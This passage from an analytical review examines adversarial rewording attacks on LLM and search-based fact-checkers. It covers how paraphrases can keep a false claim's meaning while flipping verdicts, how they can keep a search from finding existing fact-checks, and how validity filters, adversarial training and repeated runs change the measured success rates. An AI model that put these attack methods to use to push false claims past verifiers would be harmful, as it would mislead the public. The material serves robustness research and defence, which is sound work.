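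On the surrogate, recall fell from 85.4% to 40.1%, so the number of true claims it accepted fell from about 698 to 328. Precision fell from 95.1% to 61.1%, and the number of false claims it accepted rose from about 36 to 209. Net of claims that went from wrong to right, the surrogate lost about 53% of its correct verdicts on true claims and about 22% of those on false claims.

The pattern is different for HiSS, where the same arithmetic gives about 15% for sabotage and 23% for evasion. Evasion carried over almost completely, but most of the sabotage did not. The published averages for LEMMA and DEFAME don't allow the same calculation.

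DEFAME's result is also uncertain because DEFAME can answer "not enough information". Ou and colleagues define only two verdicts, true and false, and don't explain how they scored any other answer. If they counted "not enough information" as an error, DEFAME's 31.4% includes claims that it declined to judge, and an attacker who wants a verdict of "true" would not have succeeded on those claims.

### Strict rules during the search, looser rules at the end

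While the loop is running, a rewording must keep the original claim's meaning. The sentence embeddings of the two claims must have a similarity of at least 0.85, and an entailment model must predict that each claim follows from the other. A language model also checks that the fact-checker's justification is about the claim.

The final evaluation is more lenient. It lowers the minimum similarity to 0.7 and requires only that the entailment model find no explicit contradiction. People then review the rewordings that pass these looser rules but not the strict ones, to confirm that the factual intent is the same and to judge whether the text is readable.

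Ou and colleagues loosened the rules because misleading a fact-checker often requires a subtle shift in meaning, which lowers the automatic scores even when the core claim stays the same. But such shifts are also a good reason to keep the rules strict. The study does not report the success rate under the strict rules alone, how many rewordings needed human review, how many people reviewed them or how often the reviewers agreed.

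Some of the study's techniques can hardly satisfy two-way entailment. A rewording that adds a true but irrelevant fact entails the original claim, but isn't entailed by it. The truth value stays the same, so the label is preserved even though the meaning changes. Speculative framing is riskier because, like the hedging in CAMOUFLAGE's rewrites, it can make a false claim true. It will usually pass a test for contradiction, which leaves the human reviewers as the only safeguard.

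The most informative experiment on validity switched off the meaning check inside the loop and kept the final evaluation unchanged.

| | Verdicts flipped | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|
| With the meaning check | 42.1% | 36.6% |
| Without it | 43.3% | 23.1% |

Without the check, 47% of the flips failed the final evaluation, compared with 13% with it. A process that looks only for wrong verdicts evidently finds rewordings that change the claim about as readily as rewordings that preserve it. Without the final evaluation, a study would have reported a rate of 43.3%, when the valid rate was 23.1%.

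The check lowered the attacker's flip rate by only slightly more than one point. This supports the second prediction, that meaning survives, because the loop could usually find a rewording that fooled the surrogate and passed the tests. The strength of this support depends on the final evaluation, which used loose rules to count flips in both rows.

### Losing the fact-check that already exists

On the original claims, the surrogate was far more accurate than any of the targets. Ou and colleagues explain that the surrogate can often find a fact-checking article containing the original claim and a verdict on it. In those cases it doesn't have to weigh evidence, because a journalist has already done so.

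In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They gave more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims to GPT-4o Search, the March 2025 release of the same model. It linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim in 46% of its answers, which is about 72% of the answers that contained any link (64% of the total). Search raised its macro F1 score on PolitiFact's six-point scale by 0.50.

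MOCHEG probably makes the lookup especially easy. According to *RAGAR, Your Falsehood Radar* (2024), its claims come from the titles of fact-checking articles, so a claim's original wording makes a very good search query because it nearly matches the headline of the article that checks it.

This suggests that the attack could work without confusing the model. A rewording with unusual terms and no familiar name no longer resembles the headline, so the search misses the article and the model must judge the claim from the other results. Accuracy then falls towards what it would have been if nobody had ever checked the claim. This is an inference, because Ou and colleagues didn't record whether the article disappeared from the results.

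The surrogate's errors are fairly consistent with its search missing the article that would confirm or refute a claim. Without that article, the claim looks unsupported, and a cautious model may call it false. That verdict is wrong only when the claim is true, so sabotage (true claims judged false) should be more common than evasion (false claims judged true). On the surrogate, the rates were 53% for sabotage and 22% for evasion. However, persuasive rewriting produced a similar imbalance even with gold evidence, so a missed article isn't the only possible cause.

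Rewriting a claim doesn't seem to be enough to make the lookup fail. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) edited tweets and measured how well different search methods still matched them to existing fact-checks. A method scores higher when it ranks the right fact-check nearer the top. On one dataset of about 14,000 fact-checks, replacing every name lowered BM25's score by 12.4 points, but having a language model rewrite the tweets lowered it by less than one point. Several embedding models did slightly better on the rewritten tweets, and the strongest ones lost little under most kinds of edit. Indirect names are therefore more likely than complicated sentences to make a lookup fail.

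Typos lowered BM25's performance by about 15 points in that study, more than replaced names did. If failing to retrieve the fact-check were all that mattered, character-level edits should have seriously harmed any system that relies on a lookup. But a misspelling is easier to repair than a missing name. Ou and colleagues didn't run the character-level edits on the surrogate, where this comparison would have been most useful.

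### A lost lookup can't easily explain DEFAME

At least two of the targets were designed to work without published verdicts. Zhang and Gao had HiSS discard search results whose URLs contain terms such as "fact check". Braun and colleagues excluded the major fact-checking sites from DEFAME's searches and, when a claim's date was known, also excluded pages published after it. LEMMA, by contrast, adds "fake news" to one of its queries to find pages that refute the claim.

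Ou and colleagues don't say whether they kept these filters on. If they did, DEFAME couldn't retrieve PolitiFact or Snopes articles even before the claims were reworded, yet it was affected the most of the three checkers. In that case, most of its 31.4% must come from worse results from the rest of the web, weaker reasoning, or rewordings that changed the claim.

Filtering by web address doesn't remove every shortcut, because other pages may report what the fact-checkers found. Old claims are also easier to check than new ones. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) removed fact-checking sites from the evidence for AVeriTeC claims. They then compared accuracy with two pools of evidence, one limited to what was available when each claim appeared and a larger one that also included later pages. The larger pool raised accuracy by 6.3 points, about half of which they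 attribute to hindsight. On a second dataset, which contained few later pages, the difference was negligible. Rewording a claim could keep a system from finding such later coverage even if the filters work perfectly.

The order of the targets could reflect how much each one depends on search or how similar its model is to the surrogate's, and the two explanations seem about equally good. HiSS and LEMMA can answer from memory without searching, which gives a claim fewer chances to misdirect a search, while DEFAME relies more on what it finds. But DEFAME may also have run on GPT-4o, the model behind the surrogate, since Braun and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o. Three targets are too few to separate the two explanations.

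How much it matters if a checker fails to find an earlier fact-check depends on the claim. A new rumour has no earlier fact-check to find, so tests on old PolitiFact claims may overstate the effect of rewording a new rumour. But many false claims recur, and systems such as ClaimCheck start by looking for an earlier fact-check. For recurring claims, preventing these systems from finding it would be a useful attack by itself.

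### Changed justifications are not a measure of retrieval

Ou and colleagues conclude from the justifications accompanying the verdicts that their rewordings systematically disrupt both retrieval and reasoning. They didn't measure how much of the relevant evidence the searches found, compare the pages retrieved for the original and reworded claims, or give the verifier the reworded claims with the original evidence.

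DECEIVE-AFC compares the justification for each reworded claim with the one for the original, using ROUGE, MAUVE and SummaC. ROUGE counts shared words and word sequences, MAUVE compares two collections of texts, and SummaC estimates whether one text agrees with another in meaning. Higher scores mean greater similarity on all three.

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | MAUVE | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
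| Successful attacks | 0.470 | 0.257 | 0.324 | 0.385 | −0.389 |
| Failed attacks | 0.617 | 0.423 | 0.465 | 0.945 | −0.193 |

Justifications changed much more when the attack succeeded than when it failed. But a successful attack reverses the verdict, and explaining why a claim is false will differ from explaining why it is true, even when both explanations cite the same pages. This difference would appear whether the checker failed at searching or at reading what it found.

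Saved web addresses from each run would have shown whether the reworded claims still brought up the PolitiFact articles.

### No comparable test of current search agents

The systems in this experiment are old by the standards of December 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the surrogate's search version from March 2025. HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME appeared between 2023 and 2024, and Ou and colleagues don't say which language models they ran inside them or when. The choice of model matters. In Braun and colleagues' own tests on MOCHEG, with three possible labels, DEFAME's accuracy ranged from 42.1% to 59.2% depending on the model.

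Searches of the main preprint archive found no test of a 2026 model that searches the web, or of an agent that searches repeatedly, on claims reworded to keep the same meaning. The searches didn't cover news reports or company publications, where such a test may exist. Two similar studies from 2026 also reword claims but supply the evidence themselves. Cen and colleagues hold it fixed, and *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) pairs each claim with its evidence in advance.

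Newer systems search more. The verifier in *DeepFact* (2026), for example, plans varied queries for each claim and then uses detailed questions to examine the documents it finds. Tests of such agents have focused on misleading documents. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one misleading document raised the average share of reports endorsing a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. *DRNOISE* (2026) also reports large losses from misleading evidence. An input-only attacker can't plant documents, so these results show only that an agent can search repeatedly and still be misled by what it reads.

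DEFAME searches again only after a verdict of "not enough information", so a confident mistake in the first round ends the process. An agent that also looked for evidence against its own verdict might do better, but nobody has tested one on these rewordings.

The closest evidence on recent commercial systems is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC news. On ordinary questions, 71.5% of errors came from failing to find a relevant page or finding one with different details. Current systems therefore still depend heavily on the search, which the first family of rewordings is meant to misdirect.

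They then changed one fact in each question, such as who had said something, and gave the altered questions to four of the chatbots. Accuracy had been between 88% and 96%, but it fell to 70% for Grok 4, 46% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 19% for GPT-5. Grok 4 noticed the false premise only 59% of the time but often found the right answer anyway, while Claude noticed it 78% of the time but often still failed to find the right answer.

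Those edits changed the facts, so they break the meaning constraint. They show that a misleading question can make a 2026 system err even when the web contains the correct information. It is still unknown whether a faithful rewording of a false claim can do the same to such a system.

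## AtomEval: how often a successful rewrite still makes the same claim

A fact-checker makes no mistake when it changes its verdict because a rewrite changed the claim's meaning. DECEIVE-AFC showed that this can happen often. Without a meaning check inside its loop, nearly half of the flipped verdicts failed the final evaluation. In April 2026, Cen and colleagues released AtomEval, which measures the problem across several kinds of attack.

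The opening example in AtomEval is the false claim that the American film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010; the evidence dates it to 2007. Two language models rewrote the claim, and each time the verifier stopped answering "refuted". Mistral-7B's version gives the year as 2007 and adds that some insiders put the filming in 2005. It no longer makes the false claim, so the verifier had a good reason to change its answer, but the usual attack success rate (ASR) still counts it as a successful attack. GPT-4.1's version keeps 2010, and AtomEval accepts it as a valid attack.

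Even the accepted version is debatable, because it attributes the 2010 date to insider reports. Such reports could exist even though the film is from 2007, so a careful reader might call the new sentence true. Many of CAMOUFLAGE's hedged rewrites have the same problem.

### Taking a claim apart

AtomEval represents each statement in a claim as a subject, a relation, an object and a set of modifiers. The modifiers are details that can decide whether the statement is true, such as a date, place, quantity, negation or a word like "only". AtomEval then checks a rewrite as follows.

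1. A small language model extracts the statements from the original claim. Cen and colleagues trained it on 2,000 texts that they had annotated by hand, with instructions not to correct anything.
2. AtomEval turns each extracted statement back into a plain sentence.
3. An entailment model decides whether that sentence follows from the rewrite.
4. Fixed rules check that dates, quantities and words like "only" have survived.
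5. The rewrite passes if every statement in the original passes.

Let H(c, c′) be 1 if the rewrite c′ passes and 0 if it doesn't. For N false claims that the verifier first refuted correctly, with the evidence E held fixed, the validity-aware attack success rate is

VASR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(c′ᵢ, Eᵢ) ≠ refuted] · H(cᵢ, c′ᵢ)

The bracketed term is 1 when the verdict has changed and 0 otherwise. VASR differs from the ordinary ASR only by the factor H, which makes it count a changed verdict only if the rewrite still makes the original false claim.

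Two annotators judged 400 pairs of claims and rewrites, and AtomEval agreed with their final labels on 87.5%. Most of its errors were accepting bad rewrites. The published rates imply that it accepted 210 rewrites, including 40 that the annotators had rejected, and rejected only 10 that they had accepted. Splitting the claim into parts prevents many of these errors, since a version that judged the whole texts directly accepted about 110 bad rewrites.

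The audit covered all rewrites, though, and AtomEval may do worse on the ones that fooled a verifier. Wording that misleads a verifier could also mislead AtomEval's entailment model, causing it to reject a valid attack. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in benchmarks built from pairs of nearly identical sentences. When a language model filtered out pairs it labeled faulty, it disproportionately removed hard ones. The filtering raised the tested models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random had no effect.

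### A quarter of the flips survive

Cen and colleagues started from 400 refuted FEVER claims. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrote every claim once for each of five attack types, which gave 4,000 rewrites. Casual rewriting changes the words and tone. Complex rewriting adds statements, ambiguous names or reasoning about time. Fact mixing blends in facts from elsewhere, omission removes or weakens a detail, and the fifth type adds a plausible detail that the evidence doesn't mention. The verifiers were BERT and Gemma 7B, both trained on FEVER.

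The table gives the ASR, followed by the VASR.

| Type of attack | Rewriter | Gemma 7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | GPT-4.1 | 17.07% → 2.40% | 12.69% → 10.27% |
| Casual | Mistral-7B | 40.53% → 4.80% | 25.68% → 9.67% |
| Complex | GPT-4.1 | 8.00% → 7.47% | 57.10% → 51.66% |
| Complex | Mistral-7B | 68.27% → 8.80% | 90.03% → 15.11% |
| Fact mixing | GPT-4.1 | 16.53% → 8.27% | 31.12% → 13.29% |
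| Fact mixing | Mistral-7B | 37.07% → 4.27% | 58.61% → 14.20% |
| Omission | GPT-4.1 | 41.07% → 2.13% | 25.08% → 1.51% |
| Omission | Mistral-7B | 78.40% → 0.27% | 49.85% → 0.00% |
| Added detail | GPT-4.1 | 2.93% → 2.93% | 11.18% → 11.18% |
| Added detail | Mistral-7B | 41.87% → 6.67% | 38.97% → 12.69% |

The published counts add up to 2,644 flips across the two verifiers, of which 642, or 24%, passed the check. That seems to be strong evidence against the second prediction, that meaning survives, but the pass rate depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. About 49% of GPT-4.1's flips passed, compared with 14% of Mistral's.

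The sharpest fall, from 78.40% to 0.27%, was close to guaranteed, because omission rewrites deliberately remove or weaken a factual detail and AtomEval rejects any rewrite that has lost one. For the false claim "Danger UXB is a desk", GPT-4.1's omission rewrite calls *Danger UXB* a television series. That is true, so the rewrite shouldn't count as an attack. Without the omission rewrites, 68% of GPT-4.1's flips and 19% of Mistral's passed AtomEval.

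Two other features of the experiment probably raised the number of invalid flips. The rewriter's input included the evidence, which gave the correct year, and a weak model told to avoid copying the claim can easily drift towards the correct facts. The verifiers' training data also contained only supported and refuted claims, with about 2.5 times as many supported as refuted. Such a verifier has no suitable label for a rewrite that is too vague to judge, and may well label it "supported".

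GPT-4.1's complex rewrites are the study's best evidence that a rewording can fool a verifier and still make the same claim. They flipped BERT's verdict on 189 claims, and 171 of those flips passed the check. However, the one example that Cen and colleagues publish from this group is doubtful. The rewrite says that *Danger UXB* shares its name with a television series, then describes it as a type of desk. That seems to be a claim about a different thing with the same name, which evidence about the series can't refute. Complex rewriting deliberately uses ambiguous names, so the 171 may include more cases like this.

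### Similar, fluent and about something else

Cen and colleagues tested whether two simpler filters could catch the invalid rewrites. The first kept only flips where the sentence embeddings of the claim and rewrite had a similarity of at least 0.65, slightly above the 0.61 that CAMOUFLAGE required. The second kept only flips with a perplexity of at most 100. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a low value suggests fluent writing.

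Neither the similarity filter nor the fluency filter was a close substitute for AtomEval. The similarity filter lowered the ASR of GPT-4.1's omission rewrites against Gemma from 41.07% to 40.27%, but the valid rate was 2.13%. The fluency filter lowered the ASR of Mistral's complex rewrites against BERT from 90.03% to 89.43%, but the valid rate was 15.11%.

A higher similarity threshold wouldn't have fixed this. Among the rewrites that fooled BERT, GPT-4.1's omissions had an average similarity to the original of 0.84, and 94% of them were invalid. Its complex rewrites averaged 0.80, and 90% of them were valid. Raising the threshold would tend to remove the valid attacks first. Deleting a year hardly affects a sentence's embedding, and adding a subordinate clause affects it more, even though only the deletion changes the claim. Morris and colleagues' stricter constraints worked for word swaps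 partly because a word swap leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

### Putting the false claim back

If changed claims cause the flips, restoring the original claim should undo them. Cen and colleagues took 40 invalid rewrites, 20 that had fooled BERT and 20 that had fooled Gemma, and had GPT-4.1 restore the lost or altered detail with as few edits as possible, keeping the rest of the rewrite's wording. All 40 repaired versions passed AtomEval's check, and only 9 still fooled the same verifier (7 for BERT and 2 for Gemma).

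The test is small, and some repairs may have removed confusing wording along with the error. Still, it suggests that the changed claim caused most of these flips, since much of the wording stayed in place. It also shows that an attacker can sometimes fix a failed rewrite. Nine of the 40 became valid attacks after a single edit, without feedback from the verifier.

### Why AtomEval can't correct the other studies' figures

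AtomEval checks whether the original claim follows from the rewrite, but not whether the rewrite follows from the original, so the rewriter can add information. This one-way check is enough to preserve the label of a false claim, because a rewrite that implies something false is itself false, however many true details surround it.

AtomEval's rule fails for true claims. If someone adds the wrong singer to a true statement about a song's chart position, the original statement still follows from the new one, but the new one is false, and a checker is right to reject it. The rule therefore can't be used on sabotage, which accounted for most of the new errors in the persuasion study and on DECEIVE-AFC's surrogate.

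A stricter rule would also lower AtomEval's own success rates. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, annotators rejected a rewrite if it added, removed or changed any factual detail. When unsure, they asked whether any possible evidence could support one version but not the other. AtomEval labels 123 of the 171 valid complex rewrites that fooled BERT as containing unsupported additions. At most 48 could pass the stricter rule, which would lower the success rate from 51.66% to about 14.5% or less. The right rule depends on the attacker's goal. Someone spreading a false claim may not mind adding a few details, but someone testing whether a verifier is sensitive to wording needs the two claims to match.

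Multiplying the ASRs from CAMOUFLAGE or DECEIVE-AFC by 24% would not reliably estimate their valid successes, because the share of valid flips in AtomEval ranged from none to all, depending on the rewriter and the type of attack. The other studies had also already filtered their rewrites, some with human reviewers. However, DECEIVE-AFC's final rules were looser than those inside its loop, and the persuasion study required rewrites to keep the claim's label but not its meaning. Finding out how many of these studies' successes are valid requires checking the rewrites themselves.

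Even then, AtomEval would need further testing. Cen and colleagues trained its extractor on short FEVER claims and warn that it can perform poorly on implicit references and complicated claims, both common in politics. Their attackers also had only one try and no feedback. Repeated tries tend to select rewrites that have changed the claim. AtomEval also does not test the search step, and its verifiers are much weaker than the models behind commercial checkers.

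### When the claim changes and the verdict doesn't

AtomEval's results contain signs of the opposite mistake. GPT-4.1's casual rewrites flipped 64 of Gemma's verdicts and 42 of BERT's, so BERT looks more robust. But 55 of Gemma's flips came from rewrites that had lost the original claim, compared with 8 of BERT's. In 45 of those 55, the rewrite had moved to something that the evidence supports. Both verifiers read the same rewrites, so BERT was probably still answering "refuted" to many claims that had become true. (Some of the gap may come from the 69 claims that BERT misjudged at the start, which don't count.)

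An ASR can't reveal this. On a test set of only false claims, a program that always answered "refuted" would have an ASR of zero.

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested for the mistake directly by changing the numbers in true claims to make the claims false. The claims came from QuanTemp, a collection of real numerical claims from fact-checking sources, and the models received the evidence with any summary of the verdict removed. Some edits replaced the number with a random one of the same length. Others raised it by 10% and spelled it out in words, put a minus sign in front of a percentage, or replaced digits with "#" symbols. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested GPT-5.4 Pro with similar edits.

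The first column of figures below shows the share of unaltered true claims that each model labeled true. The other columns show the share of altered claims that it labeled false.

| Model | Unaltered | Random number | Changed number in words | Minus sign | Hidden digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 78.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3% | 91.1% | 68.5% | 62.8% | 10.8% |
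| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7% | 96.7% | 83.6% | 54.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 33.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1% | 90.1% | 86.1% | 39.2% | 17.0% |

NumPert's abstract reports losses of up to 62%, but its results include larger ones, such as GPT-4o-mini's fall of 74 percentage points when symbols replaced the digits. The largest losses come from the two most debatable edits, hiding the number and adding a minus sign. A claim with its number hidden is incomplete rather than false, but the models could answer only "true" or "false". Their written reasoning shows that they often treated the symbols as a blank and filled it in from the evidence. They also tended to dismiss the minus sign as a typo, as many human readers would, and NumPert had only 51 claims with that edit.

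The changed numbers written as words are a better test. GPT-4o-mini accepted 43% of claims whose figure was 10% too high, and GPT-5 accepted 14%. The models may have detected some of these errors and accepted the claims anyway. In one case, Gemini detected that the figure was about a tenth too high but treated the difference as minor, as a lenient journalist might.

These scores also favor a model that tends to answer "false", because every altered claim is false. Such a model will do badly on true claims. GPT-5 fits this pattern, with 95% of the unaltered false claims right but only 76% of the true ones. A fairer measure would count the pairs in which a model labeled the true version true and the altered version false.

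Besides numbers, models overlook changes in how strong or broad a claim is. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven language models whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The models kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said made the claim stronger or broader. They detected the removal of a hedge only 21% of the time. This is worrying for attack studies that use a language model to check whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, because a model that overlooks hedges may approve a rewrite that turns a false claim into a true one.

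### Training a verifier to ignore wording

The obvious defence against rewording is to train the verifier to give a claim and its rewordings the same verdict. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can go wrong.

The false claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai illustrates their argument. Correcting the island to "Viti Levu" changes fewer words than thoroughly paraphrasing the false claim. Suppose training makes the verifier give the same verdict to every claim within a certain distance of the original, measured in changed words. If that distance is large enough to cover the paraphrase, the verifier will refute the true claim too. If it is too small to include the true claim, the paraphrase may still fool the verifier.

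A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed texts with the same label closer together than texts with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could label a new text correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, using a classifier with certified robustness. For 87% of test images, the certificate guaranteed the correct original label under any change up to a set size. They then made changes within that limit that led human judges to see a different digit, so the label the certificate still guaranteed was now wrong. The classifier's label matched the human label on 60% of the images altered by software and 12% of those altered by hand.

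The same thing happens with language. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT on an entailment task while randomly swapping in synonyms. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 37% to 11%. But the success rate of attacks that swap one word for its opposite, which succeed when BERT keeps its old answer, rose from 57% to 63%. Training on both kinds of swap brought the rates to about 26% for synonyms and 34% for opposites. Both rates are lower than with ordinary training, although much of the protection against synonym attacks is lost. They assumed that swapping in an opposite usually changes the correct answer, but it doesn't always.

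Training a verifier on FactEval's altered claims risks teaching it to ignore dates if enough of those claims have edits like the swap of 1997 for 1979 but keep the old label.

Even training on unaltered claims can make a fact-checker worse at catching a changed number. In their 2026 experiments, Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on unaltered claims from QuanTemp. It then judged 95.8% of true claims correctly when the number was reworded but kept its value, so it would have scored well on a test of rewording alone. When the number changed and the claim became false, it was right only 8.7% of the time, down from 62.8% before training. Aarnes and Setty conclude that the model had learned to confirm the claim's wording without checking it against the evidence. The evidence, which comes from fact-checking sources, may also have contained hints of the original verdict, so the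 model could do well in training without comparing the numbers.

Adding altered claims to the training data, with correct labels, largely fixed this. The model got 97.7% of the changed numbers right, and its accuracy on reworded true claims fell only to 91.4%. But it did worse than the version with no training (78.4% versus 91.0%) on another dataset, where the claim stayed the same and the number in the evidence changed. It accepted $24.9 million as evidence that a film had made more than $25 million, apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers were close. Training on both datasets raised accuracy to about 98% on each, but the model was always given the right evidence, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain if it had to search for evidence itself.

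## Ordinary rewriting with no attacker

People often reword claims without trying to fool anyone. They fix the grammar, cut a clause, or ask a chatbot to make a sentence read better. If a fact-checker changes its verdict on 10% of these reworded claims, an attack that changes 12% of its verdicts has achieved very little. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often verdicts change after harmless rewording, and how often they change when someone submits the same claim twice.

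### Polishing scientific claims

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) measures how harmless rewording affects 11 open-weight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Each model had to decide whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported or refuted a claim. Every claim appeared twice, once with the original table or figure, which supported it, and once with an altered version that refuted it. Because the wording was the same in both cases, a model couldn't guess the verdict from the phrasing, as it can on FEVER.

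A language model rewrote each claim in five ways that researchers commonly ask for. In two further versions, it only inserted one word, either decorative, like "noteworthy", or hedging, like "approximately". Nobody selected the rewrites that did the most damage.

Each model judged every case ten times, with some randomness in its reasoning. Wu, Ho and colleagues treated the share of "supported" answers as the model's probability of that verdict, with 0.5 as the threshold. The table averages their published flip rates over the 11 models.

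| Rewrite | Verdicts changed, supported cases | Verdicts changed, refuted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar corrected | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Fluency improved | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| Conference style | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| More impressive to reviewers | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| More cautious | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| One decorative word | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| One hedging word | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 2.4% to 16.8%, and only 9 of the 154 were above 15%.

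These flip rates include changes from wrong to right, so they are not attack success rates. Qwen3-VL-4B changed its verdict on 13% to 15% of the cautiously worded cases, and its F1 score rose from 0.710 to 0.745. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a verifier is good. InternVL3-2B never changed more than 9% of its verdicts, but it gave "supported" a probability of about 0.8 whether the evidence supported the claim or refuted it.

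Chance probably caused some of the flips. Ten random runs give only a rough estimate of a probability, and the estimate from another ten runs on the original claim could fall on the other side of 0.5. Wu, Ho and colleagues don't report such a repeat. But adding one decorative word barely changes a claim, so its flip rate of 6% to 8% is a rough upper limit on the flips that chance alone would cause. Compared with that rate, correcting the grammar made almost no difference, and cautious wording added about 5 percentage points on refuted cases.

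Cautious wording had little effect on accuracy in most models. The strictest score counts a claim only if the model gets both the supported and the refuted version right. Cautious wording lowered this score in nine of the 11 models, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. Gemma 4 31B fell from 61.0% to 55.7%, and InternVL3-8B from 20.8% to 13.5%.

### Why the probabilities moved and most verdicts didn't

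The models' probabilities changed more consistently than their verdicts. On refuted cases, cautious rewriting raised the probability of "supported" in all 11 models, by an average of 0.059. A single hedging word also raised it in all 11, by an average of 0.025. On supported cases, cautious wording raised it by an average of 0.042. Cautious wording therefore made the models more inclined to accept claims in general. Because this helps with true claims and hurts with false ones, an overall accuracy score hides most of the effect, but an attacker who wants a false claim to pass still benefits from it.

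Wu, Ho and colleagues explain that most of the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1, so a small shift rarely moved one across 0.5. Suppose a verifier judges 100 false claims and gives "supported" a probability of 0.05 for 85 of them, 0.30 for ten and 0.46 for five. If hedging adds 0.06 to every probability, only the last five cross 0.5, and 5% of verdicts change. If a less certain verifier gave 0.46 to 20 of the claims, the same shift would change 20% of its verdicts.

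The gap between a claim's probability and 0.5 roughly measures the claim's distance from the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one label to another. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would move a photograph across that boundary. A claim near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it, which is also why Bethany and colleagues expected such claims to be easier to flip.

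Real shifts are much less uniform than in this example. In one published case, a cautious rewrite of a true claim raised Qwen3-VL-8B's probability of "supported" from 0.0 to 0.9, which corrected the verdict. In another, a rewrite meant to impress reviewers lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.0. The averages are small partly because changes in opposite directions cancel.

The verdicts are also stable because each is the majority of ten runs. A fact-checker that runs only once returns "supported" with roughly the measured probability, so a rise of 0.059 on refuted cases means about six more errors per 100 false claims, wherever their probabilities lie relative to 0.5. The majority vote hides most of that increase.

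Some of the shift may be justified. "Approximately 46.6%" is true of more possible results than "46.6%", so a careful verifier should find it slightly easier to support. To test this, Wu, Ho and colleagues removed rewrites that put a hedge just before a number or comparison, about a quarter of the cautious ones. For the one model they checked, the rise on refuted cases fell only from 0.045 to 0.044. But the test kept rewrites with hedges elsewhere in the sentence, such as "the results suggested", which can also weaken a claim. Four researchers checked a sample from four of the seven kinds of rewrite, and 81.8% of their judgements were that the meaning was preserved. The strictest researcher found a changed meaning in 32.7% of the rewrites they read, and the most lenient in 4.7%.

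Each claim came with its table or figure, so these results cover only the direct route.

### How often the same claim gets a different verdict

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave models 84 false claims that misrepresent real scientific studies, along with either the full study or selected passages from it, and ran each input three times. The models could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to a low 0.1. The table gives the share of claims that received the same verdict in all three runs.

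| Model | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt | Passages, short prompt | Passages, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 72.6% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 85.7% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.8% | 100% | 95.2% | 97.6% |

With the full study and the detailed prompt, GPT-5 gave more than one verdict across three runs on 27.4% of the claims. Attack studies usually compare one verdict before the rewording with one after it, so the useful figure is how often the verdicts from two runs differ. When three verdicts split two to one, two of the three possible pairs differ. Two runs of GPT-5 would therefore give different verdicts on at least 18% of claims, even with identical wording. For Claude Opus 4.7 in the same setting, the figure is zero.

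Stability is not accuracy, however. In that setting, Claude Opus 4.7 called only 45% of these false claims incorrect, compared with 75% for GPT-5.

Repeated runs disagree most on claims near the decision boundary. If a model answers "supported" with probability p in each independent run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 9.5% when p is 0.05 and almost 50% when p is 0.46. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this pattern in automated marking, where a model decides whether an answer meets a criterion. Over five identical passes through one dataset, about 3% of the model's verdicts changed at least once, all on cases where its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

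Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its most probable next word, doesn't remove the variation. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four commercial models compare chatbot answers at temperature zero, running each model ten times on identical inputs. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the model and benchmark. One suspected cause is that a server processes many users' requests together, which slightly changes the rounding in its arithmetic. Pavlíček and colleagues also found that their fact-checker sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests, though this happened less often when a single loaded copy of the model handled all of them.

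Live search can add much more variation. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audited Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit and writes a summary. Two runs of the same query returned exactly the same sources only 41.8% of the time in large communities and 24.6% in smaller ones. In the smaller communities, 74.8% of answers were nearly identical when the sources matched, compared with 0.01% when they differed. Differently worded answers can still agree on the facts, so these figures don't show how often a fact-checker's verdict would change.

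### Reading a flip rate against a rerun

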